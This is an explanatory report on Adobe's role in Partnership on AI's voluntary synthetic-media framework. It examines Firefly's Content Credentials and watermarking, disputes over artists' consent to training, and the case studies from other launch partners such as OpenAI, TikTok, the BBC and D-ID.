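# Adobe and the Partnership on AI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media

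## The framework and what Adobe agreed to

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that someone has generated or modified, usually with AI, such as a cloned voice or a photograph of a flood that never happened. They are often realistic enough to pass as real. In February 2023 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, became one of ten launch partners of *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), Partnership on AI's voluntary framework for synthetic media. A month later Adobe introduced Firefly, its own family of generative AI models. The Framework has twenty numbered practices for people who build the tools, make the content or publish it. Nearly everything in the document is a recommendation, so backing it bound Adobe to much less than the twenty practices.

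### Who wrote it

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit, in 2016, and Apple joined the next year. Leibowicz (2025) reports in *Regulating Reality* that PAI has more than 120 partner organisations, most of them from civil society. Claire Leibowicz led the work on the Framework and is a PAI employee, as she declares. Much of PAI's money comes from companies. Each for-profit partner makes a yearly charitable contribution, but the bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors on the board, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*.

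Adobe joined Partnership on AI (PAI) before the Framework existed. When PAI announced the move, it tied it to the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a group that Adobe co-founded in 2019 to promote records of where a digital file came from and how people have edited it. Adobe then helped develop the Framework. PAI first called the project a code of conduct, and in *PAI Developing Ethical Guidelines for Synthetic Media* it promised to develop the code "with leadership from WITNESS, Adobe, and Microsoft" (WITNESS is a human rights organisation). It is less clear how much of the wording Adobe shaped. On the Framework's website, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, PAI calls itself the "primary arbiter" of the language.

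Drafting ran from January 2022 to January 2023. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks. Partnership on AI (PAI) had also held seven convenings and more than 25 sessions with individual stakeholders by the time it published *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022). By the launch, PAI counted more than 50 organisations and more than 100 contributors.

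The draft that PAI put out for comment, Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022), was firmer than the text Adobe ended up backing. Its sections had the heading "Commitments", where the final ones have "Practices". For toolmakers the main changes were these:

| Subject | Draft, summer 2022 | Final text, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "Require disclosure" where not knowing about the synthesis would matter | "Take steps to provide disclosure mechanisms" |
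| Data for detection tools | "Commit to sharing relevant data" | "Support additional research" on future data sharing |
| Use policy | One that toolmakers "will adhere to, enforce, and report on" | One that users should follow and providers "seek to enforce" |

PAI also dropped a line asking platforms to publish their detection rates, including false positives and false negatives. But it tightened the guidance for news outlets. In the draft, they were to avoid unattributed synthetic content or misrepresenting sources "with the intent to deceive". In the final version, PAI removed the test of intent and asked for labelling clear enough that no reasonable viewer could be misled. We can't tell from comparing the two texts which changes Adobe or anyone else wanted.

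### The launch

PAI published the Framework on 27 February 2023. The launch partners were Adobe, the broadcasters BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, and the synthetic media startups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Each supplied a statement for PAI's announcement, *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*.

Adobe's statement came from Andy Parsons, its senior director for the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI). He mostly talked about the CAI's launch in 2019, its growth to more than 900 members, and its work against misinformation. He then said that Adobe was committed to "advancing standards and frameworks" for ethical creation and use of digital content, and was excited to be involved. He named none of the practices and promised no change to any Adobe product. The BBC's director of research and development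 also gave few specifics, but he said the broadcaster expected to reflect the work in its editorial guidelines "as appropriate".

### Roles, and two kinds of disclosure

PAI sorts its recommendations by role. Builders make the technology, and they include startups, open-source developers and app stores. Creators, from studios to hobbyists, make the content. Distributors publish or host it. PAI divides distributors into "active" channels such as broadcasters, which mostly carry their own material, and "passive" ones such as social media platforms, which mostly carry other people's.

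An organisation can have more than one role. In its case study for PAI, Adobe (2024) calls itself a Builder and lists disclosure mechanisms, transparency to users and a published use policy as the practices it applied. Adobe is arguably also a Distributor, since it runs the image library Adobe Stock, but it chose to describe itself in terms of the Builder practices.

Most of what PAI asks of any role concerns disclosure, which means signaling that a piece of media is synthetic. Direct disclosure is a signal people can see or hear. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), in *From Principles to Practices*, describe how the BBC used it in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous that hid members' identities behind AI-generated faces. The narrator explained the technique at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. Indirect disclosure is stored in the file for software to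 read. For example, an image might carry a signed record naming the program that made it, which viewers would see only if an app or website displayed it. Such records usually follow the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The CAI, a separate body, promotes their use.

Watermarks can be direct or indirect disclosure. PAI's Framework lists "watermarking" under direct disclosure. PAI's later guide, *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods*, separates visible watermarks from invisible ones such as Google's SynthID, which only a detector can find. The two kinds of disclosure also depend on each other, since a platform often needs the embedded signal before it can decide whether to show a label.

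### What PAI asks of a toolmaker

Practices 1 to 3 are broad and apply to everybody. They cover working together against harmful uses, sharing research on which uses are harmful, and pursuing "reasonable mitigation strategies" when people use the techniques to cause harm. Practices 4 to 9 are for Builders.

Under practice 4, Builders should be open with users about what their tools can and cannot do and about the risks of synthetic media. Practice 5 covers disclosure mechanisms for Creators and Distributors, which may be "direct and/or indirect, depending on the use case and context". This leaves the company a good deal of choice. Practice 6 is more specific, saying that Builders should make "best efforts" to embed indirect signals when they develop code and datasets, train models and apply software, and should aim for signals that are accurate and hard to forge. PAI concedes in a note that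 durable disclosure is still an open research problem.

Under Practice 7, Builders should support research into which data it might be useful for companies to share. Under Practice 8, they should take steps towards technology whose output is as detectable as possible by forensic methods "without stifling innovation in photorealism". More convincing images are generally harder to detect, and PAI leaves each Builder to decide how to balance the two aims. Builders should also take steps towards lasting marks that others can find, such as watermarks or cryptographically bound records, which PAI wants available as open source. Practice 9 is to publish a policy on ethical use, with restrictions that the provider tries to enforce.

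An outsider can easily check some of this, such as whether Adobe publishes a use policy or, with the right software, whether a file from one of its tools carries a signed record. But "take steps", "support" and "best efforts" set no threshold. A Builder whose watermark fails after one screenshot may still have made its best efforts. No Builder practice calls for a visible label on each output, so a company can embed a signal, leave the labelling to others and still be within the recommendations.

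### Whose consent

On its website, PAI lists consent among the Framework's core concepts, next to disclosure and transparency. It means the consent of people whose face or voice appears in synthetic media. In arguments about generative AI, people also use the word for a different issue, whether illustrators and photographers have agreed to let a company train a model on their work.

Two of the twenty practices deal with consent. Under Practice 10, Creators should tell their audience how they received informed consent from the subjects of manipulated content, except where the content serves "reasonable artistic, satirical, or expressive ends". Read strictly, this only recommends that Creators explain how they got consent. The 2022 draft more plainly asked them to "ensure" that they had it. Under Practice 17, active Distributors such as broadcasters should make sure that both the creator and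 the people depicted have agreed to the distribution of the content, even if those people had already agreed to its making. The framework has no equivalent practice for social media platforms.

No Builder practice mentions consent, and none did in the draft. A toolmaker could therefore follow practices 4 to 9 without asking whether its users have permission from the people they depict. However, an appendix lists non-consensual sexual content among the harms that everyone should try to mitigate, and a use policy under practice 9 could forbid it. WITNESS later proposed that the Framework encourage, but not require, seeking consent when a real person's likeness is involved in the "input or output" of the generation process. This amendment would cover an earlier stage of production, but it still concerns only likeness.

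The Framework does not cover consent from the creators of training material, so none of its practices called for anything Adobe has done about artists' permission. The Builder practices mention training data only as a place to embed traceable signals. PAI's introduction names copyright, the future of work and "even the meaning of art" as ethical issues that synthetic media raise, but the document's stated aims are to reduce harm from abuse, increase transparency and help audiences recognise what they are looking at. In a late 2024 interview for Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, Leibowicz listed what data models can take "from publishers and creatives" among the questions the Framework had not yet explored.

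PAI promised a yearly review of the Framework, and Leibowicz and Cardona listed guidance on consent from people whose images appear in media among the changes for future versions. PAI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, also from 2024, again announced updates to the Framework. In August 2026 the practices on PAI's website still had their 2023 wording.

### What joining required

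Organisations that formally joined agreed to take part in PAI's "community of practice", a group of supporters who discuss how to apply the recommendations, and to contribute a yearly case example or analysis exploring the Framework in their own technology or products. Directly after these two obligations, PAI states that it "will not be auditing or certifying organizations." The website also lists attendance at one or two meetings in 2023 as an expectation.

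Adobe had to write a case study as a condition of joining, whereas the twenty practices were guidance, and nobody at PAI had the job of checking whether Adobe followed them. Leibowicz and Cardona write that PAI could not mandate the guidelines but could enforce the reporting, and that it hoped published cases would let civil society hold the companies to account. Whether the cases do so depends on what the companies put in them. PAI compares the framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws", which slightly overstates its force, because courts enforce constitutions.

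### Objections at the launch

MIT Technology Review blurred the distinction by reporting that ten companies had "signed up" to the guidelines and calling the disclosure part a pact. But it also reported the main objections on the day of the launch.

Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it was useful to start the conversation but said that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work". Part of the problem is that some companies don't take part. The magazine gave the example of Stability AI, whose open-source image generator, Stable Diffusion, lets people make deepfakes whatever OpenAI or Adobe does. Farid wanted mandatory watermarks on all AI-generated content. He also wanted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, all PAI partners, to ban services for making non-consensual sexual deepfakes from their clouds and app stores. He asked why companies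 that acknowledged such serious harms were not considering whether to build the technology at all.

Two other critics focused on training data. Ilke Demir, a researcher at Intel, said the Framework lacked detail on how developers train their systems, on what data, and with what biases. She said a generator that produces only white people also does harm, which the Framework's list of harms does not include. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group that had resigned from PAI in 2020, noted that the Framework did not address toxic content in training sets. In the remarks quoted, both critics were concerned with the quality of the data, and neither asked whether the people who made it had agreed to its use.

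Henry Ajder, a generative AI expert who had contributed to the guidelines, was more hopeful and thought they could show companies what to look out for as they adopted the technology. Leibowicz interviewed thirteen participants in PAI's synthetic media work for her 2025 paper, and they were still divided about voluntary rules. One, from industry, called voluntary guidelines an important first step towards agreement and said legislators could then draw lessons from them. Another industry participant, who had worked on voluntary commitments, said they were good for learning why companies sign up but "not effective at motivating action of any kind". That second judgement deserves some weight because it came from someone who had thought PAI's work worth joining.

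## Adobe's report on labels and consent in Firefly

In March 2024, a year after introducing Firefly, Adobe delivered the case study it owed PAI. Adobe wrote that people had by then used Firefly to make nearly 6 billion assets. It had decided early on that every asset would have an embedded Content Credential, a signed record that identifies the file as AI-generated and lists the model and version. Adobe was describing its own product on a form PAI had designed, and the report was not audited. Adobe gave no figures for how many credentials survive once the files are online, how many people look at them, or how many accounts it had closed for removing them. It explained the mechanism fairly clearly, and its technical papers and help pages provide much of the remaining detail.

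### One image, from prompt to platform

When a user downloads an image from Firefly, Firefly displays a notification that it is attaching Content Credentials. According to Adobe's help page for Firefly, this record lists the date, the app, the AI tool, the general type of action, such as "Created", and Adobe as the issuer. It includes the user's name only if the user has chosen to add it.

Two Adobe employees, Collomosse and Parsons (2024), describe such a record in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* as a list of statements about the image. The only compulsory statement is a cryptographic hash of the pixels, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the picture. The software then signs the whole list cryptographically, so anyone can check that Adobe issued the record and that it belongs to this exact image.

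The user can read the record by dropping her picture into Verify, Adobe's inspection tool. A newspaper could use open-source tools to display the picture with a small icon that opens the same information. But if she posts it on a social network, the platform may delete the metadata during the upload, and the picture of the flood then circulates with nothing attached to show where it came from. Collomosse and Parsons wrote in 2024 that every social media site routinely deleted metadata. Some have since adopted the standard, but an Adobe researcher said in August 2026 that "many platforms" remove metadata (Adobe Research, 2026).

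Adobe counts the download notice as direct disclosure, which is a generous reading. Adobe shows the notice to the person who made the image, who already knows it is synthetic. People who see the image in their feeds never see the notice. The clickable icon is closer to what PAI had in mind, but it appears only if a publisher installs it. Adobe confirms in a 2026 FAQ that it does not automatically add visible AI labels to content.

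### Getting a lost credential back

Adobe combines signed metadata with a fingerprint and an invisible watermark. The metadata is hard to forge but very easy to strip out, so the fingerprint and watermark serve mainly to recover it.

For the fingerprint, Adobe stores a copy of the credential (not the image) on its servers, indexed by a compact code. A neural network computes this code from how the picture looks. A cryptographic hash wouldn't work because resizing the picture changes it, so Adobe's engineers trained the network to give nearly the same code to a picture and its resized or recompressed copies, and a different code to an edited version. To recover a credential, the software finds the closest codes in its index, and a second network compares each candidate with the picture to reject false matches. Nobody can strip the fingerprint from the file because it isn't stored there. Collomosse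 and Parsons report that Adobe was already applying it to many millions of Firefly images a day in 2024.

Fingerprinting alone doesn't scale well, though. A browser would have to query a server about every image without metadata on a page, which is slow and raises privacy concerns. If the query found nothing, the reader still wouldn't know whether a platform had stripped the credential or the image had never had one.

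A watermark deals with this by signalling that there is a credential to look up. Adobe's version, TrustMark, spreads a faint pattern across the pixels. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark FAQ*, the pattern holds 100 bits, about 30 of which are used to correct up to four misread bits. The remaining 70 or so are far too few to hold a credential, but they are enough for more than a billion trillion different identifiers. Software reads the identifier and fetches the matching credential without searching for the nearest match. Adobe designed the pattern to survive screenshots and the changes platforms usually make to images.

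Anyone can read or write a TrustMark, so a forger could copy the identifier from a genuine news photograph into the picture of the flood. But the photograph's signed credential contains the photograph's fingerprint, so the software can compare that fingerprint with the picture on the screen and detect that they don't match.

These measures work best against accidental loss. Someone who wants to hide an image's origin can delete the metadata and then erase the watermark. Adobe publishes the code for erasing TrustMark because people who edit an image need to replace the old mark cleanly. The fingerprint would remain, but it would help only a viewer who ran a search. In its case study for PAI, Adobe promised a watermark that would "ensure permanent binding" between the record and the image, which is more than Adobe's engineers claim for the technique.

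### Whether the watermark shipped

In March 2024 Firefly had the metadata and the fingerprint, and the watermark was due in "the next iteration of Firefly image generation". That October Adobe (2024) announced that it would combine all three techniques in Adobe Content Authenticity, a separate free web app for people to sign their own work. PetaPixel's *Why Photographers Should Care About the New Content Authenticity App* (2025) described the same combination when the app became available in April 2025.

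It is much less clear whether Adobe ever added the watermark to Firefly's own images. In a November 2024 thread started by the user imagetw on Adobe's forum, someone reported that Adobe's checking tool no longer recognised a Firefly image after they opened it in an editor and saved it unchanged. This is weak evidence against a watermark, since the tool may not have looked for one. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) found only C2PA marking in Firefly's output but did not test for TrustMark.

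Adobe's later documentation doesn't confirm whether an ordinary Firefly image has a watermark either. In April 2026, Adobe's help page for Firefly described metadata and a cloud copy for recovery, but no watermark. When Adobe extended automatic marking to more of its products that August, it described only metadata in *Generative AI content transparency*. *Content Credentials*, a page for business customers, says that invisible watermarking and fingerprinting protect the metadata, but does not say that this applies to Firefly. Adobe did ship a watermark about a year after the case study, but it was for people signing their own work.

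### Rules for users

Adobe also relies on its contract with users. Under the terms it quoted to PAI, Firefly users must not remove or alter watermarks or credentials, or otherwise try to mislead others about where the output came from. In the May 2026 version of its guidelines, Adobe also forbids disabling credentials and reserves the right to disable the accounts of users who break the rules.

The ban on removing the metadata is narrower than it looks. When Kyle_90 (2023), in *Question about Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly*, raised it on the company's forum, a community manager replied that Adobe doesn't prohibit editing tools that happen to drop the metadata. The ban is aimed at people who remove it deliberately, for example to mislead others. It also binds only Adobe's customers, so it doesn't apply to a platform that strips the flood picture's credential or a stranger who saves the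 picture and crops it.

### The problems Adobe named

PAI asked each company about obstacles. Adobe reported that its own staff had warned that the public might not know about credentials or accept them. Many people first encounter one when they download an image from Firefly. Adobe hoped that a series featuring artists who use credentials would help, and said that consumers would have to learn both what the technology can do and what it can't.

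On the problem of credentials being stripped from files, Adobe defined success as "ubiquity", with credentials in cameras, editing software and social media. A missing credential would then be a reason to examine a picture more closely. This seems a long way off, because viewers can learn almost nothing from a missing credential as long as platforms delete them from honest and dishonest uploads alike. The TrustMark FAQ is more cautious, saying that missing provenance is not in itself a signal, except perhaps for a publisher who normally supplies it. Adobe also raised the "liar's dividend", meaning that once people know about deepfakes, a guilty person can dismiss genuine footage as one. It thought universal adoption would help with this too, because people could then show that real footage was real.

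Adobe had not yet worked out how to label work made only partly with AI. It expected most content to include some AI elements soon, so the label "AI" would cover both a photograph with a lamp post removed and a hoax image of an entirely invented street. Two years later, Adobe's help page for Firefly said that credentials would be attached automatically only when Firefly had generated 100% of the pixels. Since August 2026, when new transparency laws led Adobe to widen the marking, the metadata can also record whether a file was wholly generated or modified with AI. This distinguishes the retouched photograph from the invented street, but still puts a removed lamp post and a swapped face in the same category.

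### How much the Framework changed

Adobe says that the Framework gave its teams "guidance and clarity", and that its leaders quickly decided to attach credentials to Firefly's output "in keeping with" the Framework and Adobe's own ethics programme. PAI also writes in its summary of Adobe's case study that the Framework provided guidance on disclosure.

The Framework probably didn't have a large influence on Firefly's disclosure system. Firefly's beta came out only a few weeks after the Framework, which is too little time to design such a system. Adobe had been building provenance tools since the CAI began in 2019, and from 2022 every image customers downloaded from Adobe Stock came with a credential. Adobe lists its earlier work on credentials among the advantages it had when building Firefly.

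Adobe helped draft the Framework, so the discussions at PAI may have shaped Firefly before the Framework was final. But Adobe could just as easily have steered PAI towards the kind of disclosure Adobe already had. The case study doesn't show which happened, because Adobe never identifies a feature that it added, changed or dropped because of the Framework. PAI's form didn't require one. PAI asked companies to identify the opportunities that using the Framework had created for them, which more or less assumes that there were some.

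Adobe lists a "Do Not Train" tag for artists among the Framework's benefits, though none of the practices called for one. The Framework's most plausible effects are smaller. It may have given more influence to people inside Adobe who already wanted disclosure, and it required the company to publish an account of what it had done.

### The training data and the people who supplied it

Adobe told PAI that it trained the first Firefly model on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content and public domain work. It says in its *Commitments to creators* that it trains Firefly only on content it has permission to use, and never on customers' content. Adobe Stock contributors count as suppliers under a separate licence, and their permission comes from a contract.

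Several Adobe Stock contributors said in June 2023 that they had never knowingly consented to AI training. Dean Samed, a British digital artist with more than 2,000 images on Adobe Stock, said in VentureBeat's *Adobe Stock creators aren’t happy with Firefly* that he could not recall any notice about it. Eric Urquhart said that when he joined in 2012, "no one was thinking about AI". Rob Dobi, who has photographed abandoned buildings for twenty years, found Firefly images of such buildings that could pass for his own. The contributors objected that Adobe was using their work to build a competitor to it, and thought the company should have told them beforehand and let them opt out.

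Adobe's March 2022 agreement lets it use contributors' work for purposes that include "developing new features and services". Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, thought that such broad language left the artists with a weak legal case. Nathaniel Bach, an entertainment lawyer, was less sure. He said that courts have disagreed about whether old contracts cover new technologies, and that much depends on how broad the wording is and how long ago the parties signed. Adobe may well have had legal permission from Urquhart, but the ethical complaint remains, because he couldn't have given informed consent in 2012 to a use he had no way of imagining.

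Adobe responded by paying contributors a "Firefly bonus", first in September 2023, when it released the commercial version, and every year since. In its September 2026 FAQ, Adobe says that the amount is at its discretion and depends on the work it considered for training and how many licences that work sold. It still offers no opt-out. When a contributor complained about this in the forum thread *Contributors cannot opt out of AI/ML training* (2025), another user suggested deleting the images, but that would not affect models Adobe has already trained.

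### Rivals' images in the training set

A month after the case study, Bloomberg reported that Adobe had also trained Firefly on AI-generated images, including some from competitors such as Midjourney. Bloomberg Government published the story on 12 April 2024 as *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024), and The Star reprinted it as *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024).

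The images had come from Adobe Stock, which began formally accepting AI-generated submissions in late 2022. By the time of the report, these made up about 14% of the library, or 57 million images. Contributors had to mark them as AI-generated but did not have to name the tool. Adobe confirmed that such images were about 5% of Firefly's training images, and said it moderates every submission to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

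Some contributors already knew that Firefly's training set included AI-generated content. In June 2023 an Adobe employee promised on the chat platform Discord that the commercial version would have a new training set, "leaving Gen AI content out of it". In September another employee wrote there that Adobe had decided to include it after all because it improved the dataset. People who worked on Firefly told Bloomberg that colleagues had disagreed about the practice from early on.

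Adobe's statement to PAI was accurate as far as it went, since the AI-generated images were Adobe Stock images. But Adobe had marketed Firefly as the alternative to models built on scraped pictures, and Midjourney is one of them. The work of an illustrator who had never dealt with Adobe could therefore have been scraped by Midjourney and influenced Firefly through Midjourney's images. Moderation, which can catch a copied logo, does not secure that illustrator's consent. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, told Bloomberg that the practice probably did not make Firefly less safe for commercial use, but that it did undermine the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors. Brian Penny, who had submitted thousands of images made mostly with Midjourney and received a bonus for them, thought Adobe should not have used them.

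Adobe kept using AI-generated content for training. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe’s Promises to Creators* (2024) reported in September that the second bonus would cover this content. The FAQ for the 2026 bonus lists it too, so Adobe is at least open about the practice now.

### "Do Not Train"

In the case study, Adobe described a "Do Not Train" tag that artists could attach to their files through Content Credentials, and predicted that industries would adopt it quickly because it was now part of the C2PA specification. The tag has become a setting in the Content Authenticity app, worded "I request that generative AI models not train on or use my content". To select it, users must give a verified name or connect a social media account. A screenshot in Adobe's *Behind the design*, an interview with the app's design lead, shows the setting marked "experimental".

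Adobe has made its own products respect the request. Firefly blocks users from uploading a tagged picture as a style reference. Adoption outside the company has not been quick. The only outside supporter that Adobe lists is Spawning, a firm that collects opt-outs from AI training. Spawning had signed up by October 2024, and in August 2026 Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* still named only Firefly and Spawning.

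The setting also does not help the contributors who complained in 2023, because they cannot refuse training and still sell through Adobe Stock. Adobe uses the Adobe Stock library to train Firefly, so it does not accept tagged work there, according to *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference*.

### Other companies' models

In 2025 Adobe began offering other companies' models inside Firefly. The first partners included Google, OpenAI and Runway, according to Creative Bloq's *Adobe's made its most controversial AI move yet*. In November 2026 Adobe and Google announced that Google DeepMind's models would power features in Photoshop and Premiere as well as Firefly (Revell, 2026, *Adobe, Google broaden AI partnership across creative and workplace apps*). By then Firefly also offered models from ByteDance, Kling and ElevenLabs.

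Adobe's claim about licensed training data has always covered only its own models, so adding partner models to Firefly doesn't make it false. But the claim is now much less informative, because "made in Firefly" no longer implies that Adobe's training data was used. Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* pointed out in 2025 that the partners have not made Adobe's commitments about what they train on. Adobe tells users that they are responsible for deciding whether a partner model suits their project, considering how its developer trained it and whether it is safe for commercial use, but few designers can find this out. Ian Dean, in Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model*, argued that Adobe should make the difference clear when users generate content instead of leaving it to the documentation.

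Adobe has protected its customers more carefully than the artists whose work its partners trained on. According to *Partner models in Firefly Creative Production for Enterprise*, it accepts a partner only if the developer or host agrees by contract not to train on customers' content. For that product, Adobe also offers indemnity on some Google and OpenAI models. It describes no equivalent condition about whose work the partner has already trained on.

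Adobe's disclosure practices have held up better than its consent practices. Adobe now also attaches its metadata to the output of supported partner models, and the metadata can include the model's name. If the metadata is intact, a client who receives the file can find out that the image came from another company's model, but not whose work was used to train it.

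## The other partners' case studies

Adobe's case study was one of eleven that PAI published on 12 March 2024. Each of the ten launch partners wrote one, and PAI added its own on synthetic audio in elections. Eight more organisations had joined by that summer. Five of them published case studies on 19 November (Partnership on AI, 2024): Meta, Microsoft, the image authentication firm Truepic, the child safety nonprofit Thorn, and researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, a blog post from the first half of 2025, discusses the last three, which came from Google and the nonprofits Meedan and Code for Africa. In total, 18 supporters contributed one case study each.

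The other launch partners filled in the same form as Adobe, and nobody audited their answers either. But several solved the same problems as Adobe in different ways, which makes Adobe's choices easier to see.

### Signals for the platforms

OpenAI also had to decide how people could recognise pictures from its image generator, DALL·E 3, but it trusted metadata much less than Adobe did. It explains in Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024) that anyone can remove metadata by taking a screenshot, and that determined people can evade watermarks fairly easily. It therefore started with a classifier, a model that predicts from the picture itself whether DALL·E 3 made it and doesn't rely on added data that someone could strip from the file.

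In early internal tests, OpenAI's classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate on cropped, resized or compressed ones. Adobe gave PAI no comparable figures. OpenAI didn't say how often the classifier mistook other images for DALL·E's, which matters when most images come from elsewhere. If 10 of every 10,000 images on a website came from DALL·E and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 100 other images along with those 10.

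The classifier also doesn't help ordinary readers, because OpenAI decides who may use it and planned to start with a few trusted testers in the first half of 2024. Anyone can read an Adobe credential if it is still attached. OpenAI complained that PAI gave no guidance on whether to prioritize durability or openness. The complaint is fair, since practices 5 and 6 recommend disclosure without mentioning its downsides.

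Some of OpenAI's caution came from the failure of its classifier for AI-written text, which it released in January 2023 and withdrew that July. The tool was not accurate enough, and people might have relied on it for serious decisions despite the limitations OpenAI had stated. OpenAI concluded that a weak detection tool can do harm by giving people false confidence. Leibowicz and Cardona singled this out as the kind of honest reflection they wanted from every partner.

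The title of OpenAI's case is odd, because a classifier doesn't build anything into an image. But Leibowicz and Cardona note that by the time PAI published the case, OpenAI had started attaching C2PA metadata to DALL·E's output. So OpenAI had adopted the method it was describing to PAI as easily evaded, and anyone who read only the case study would have missed this.

TikTok has to label pictures and videos made with other companies' tools. According to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, it gave users a switch to turn on when they post something wholly generated or significantly edited with AI, but found it hard to decide which edits count as significant. Because the switch depends on users' honesty, TikTok asked Builders for more metadata and watermarks, which it said "would greatly benefit our detection and labeling efforts".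 Two months later, it began reading Content Credentials to label some uploads automatically, according to TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024). Adobe had this sort of use in mind for its credentials, but TikTok arranged it with the C2PA and might well have done so without the Framework.

Bumble made the same request to address a harder problem, fake dating profiles with AI-generated pictures. To earn a badge on the app, users take a selfie in a pose Bumble picks at random from 100. From the second half of 2022, Bumble saw more fake profiles attempting this check with such pictures, and some got through. In Partnership on AI's *How Bumble is preventing malicious AI-generated dating profiles* (2024), the company asks that the biggest image generators attach C2PA records to everything by default, so that a missing record would become suspicious,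 as Adobe also hoped.

But a romance scammer can pick a generator that attaches no record, so Adobe's credentials help Bumble mainly with people who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

In the end Bumble relied on scammers' behaviour, because whatever tool they use for their pictures, they leave traces such as IP addresses, swiping speed and the number of messages they send. Bumble reports good results from this but gives no figures. In the third quarter of 2023 it also changed its rules to forbid profile photos with effects so heavy that nobody can tell who is in them. Bumble linked this change to its discussions of synthetic media, while Adobe never identified anything that concrete.

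### Two broadcasters

CBC News considered a technique nearly the same as the BBC's face swapping and turned it down. The recovering alcoholics the BBC interviewed had to stay anonymous, but blurring so many faces would have weakened the programme, and blurring can make an interviewee look like a criminal. The BBC reports in Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024) that everybody agreed to the face swap before filming began, and that telling viewers about it added nothing to the cost, though the swapping itself cost extra. The crew had to film all the key interviews on one day, under identical conditions, and one man's beard made the work harder.

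CBC wanted to protect crime victims, whose faces it would normally blur. According to Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI*, CBC worried about the victims' privacy and about how audiences would perceive synthetic faces. Leibowicz and Cardona add that the software's supplier had not taken enough responsibility for what its tool did.

The BBC had some of the same privacy concerns. An outside graphics company had handled its interviewees' real faces, and the BBC thought doing the work in-house would protect the interviewees better. The two broadcasters disagreed mainly about whether viewers who know little about synthetic media can understand it with a narrator's explanation and a caption. The BBC's experience doesn't settle this, because it had not studied what its audience thought of the swapped faces or whether people understood the captions.

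The Framework's contribution to the BBC's decisions is also unclear. The documentary aired on 7 December 2022, almost three months before the Framework's launch. The BBC calls it "a meaningful implementation of the Framework", but at the time the BBC was applying its own editorial guidelines.

### People who cannot consent

In 2021 D-ID, a company that turns photographs into talking presenters, helped make videos in which five women killed in domestic violence in Israel appear to urge others to seek help. D-ID asked the women's closest relatives for consent and left out any woman whose relatives disagreed with each other. The families helped write the scripts, and actors supplied the voices. Each woman introduces herself with "I was" and her name. D-ID put disclaimers on the website and on every post.

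This standard of consent is demanding, but D-ID can't have got it from the Framework. In Partnership on AI's *How AI video company D-ID received consent to digitally resurrect victims*, the company says it noticed a tension with the Framework's practices "right from the project's inception", which was before PAI had begun to draft them. It also concedes that the Framework "didn't fundamentally alter" its procedures. Yet in PAI's press release for the cases, *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, D-ID's Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech said the Framework "guided us in engaging deeply with the victims' families".

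WITNESS doesn't make synthetic media, so its case study for Partnership on AI, *How much transparency does an artist need to provide*, examines work by the artist Santiago Barros. Argentina's military dictatorship took around 500 children from parents it had killed or made disappear. Barros used Midjourney to merge photographs of the parents from a public archive run by the children's grandmothers and suggest what the missing children might look like as adults. He posted the portraits on Instagram without first asking the grandmothers' organisation or other relatives, and only hashtags such as "#ia" (the Spanish abbreviation for AI) hinted at how he had made them. Somebody searching for a relative could have mistaken an invented face for a real lead. The grandmothers praised the project but warned that only DNA matching is infallible.

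WITNESS concluded that artists should generally seek consent even when the photographs are public, and consider asking relatives or an estate when the person is dead or missing.

In both of these cases, consent means permission to use someone's face. WITNESS asked whether the families had agreed to the portraits and whether Midjourney had done enough to mark them, but it didn't ask whose pictures Midjourney had trained on. It judged the existing provisions for Builders sufficient for the case's consent problems, although no Builder practice mentions consent. So even WITNESS, the human rights organisation that examined consent most closely, didn't address Adobe's treatment of artists.

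### PAI's reading of the first cases

Leibowicz and Cardona drew seven best practices from the March 2024 cases and sorted them under three themes.

| Theme | Cases | Best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Creative and malicious content | Synthesia, Respeecher, Bumble | Builders and Creators should moderate content, as Distributors do. Organisations should document how they decide unclear cases. |
| Disclosure | Adobe, BBC, CBC, OpenAI, TikTok | Builders and Creators should add indirect signals that help Distributors. Labels need broader public education to work. Creative work needs labels too, with more care in the design. |
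| Consent | D-ID, WITNESS, PAI | Creators should seek consent when they use a real person's likeness. For satire, they should consider power, public status and possible harm. |

Synthesia, which makes videos with AI presenters, was the main example of moderation because it blocks misleading videos about subjects such as sexual health and cryptocurrency when users try to make them. Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, warned that an obvious label on a character's voice could spoil a story for the audience.

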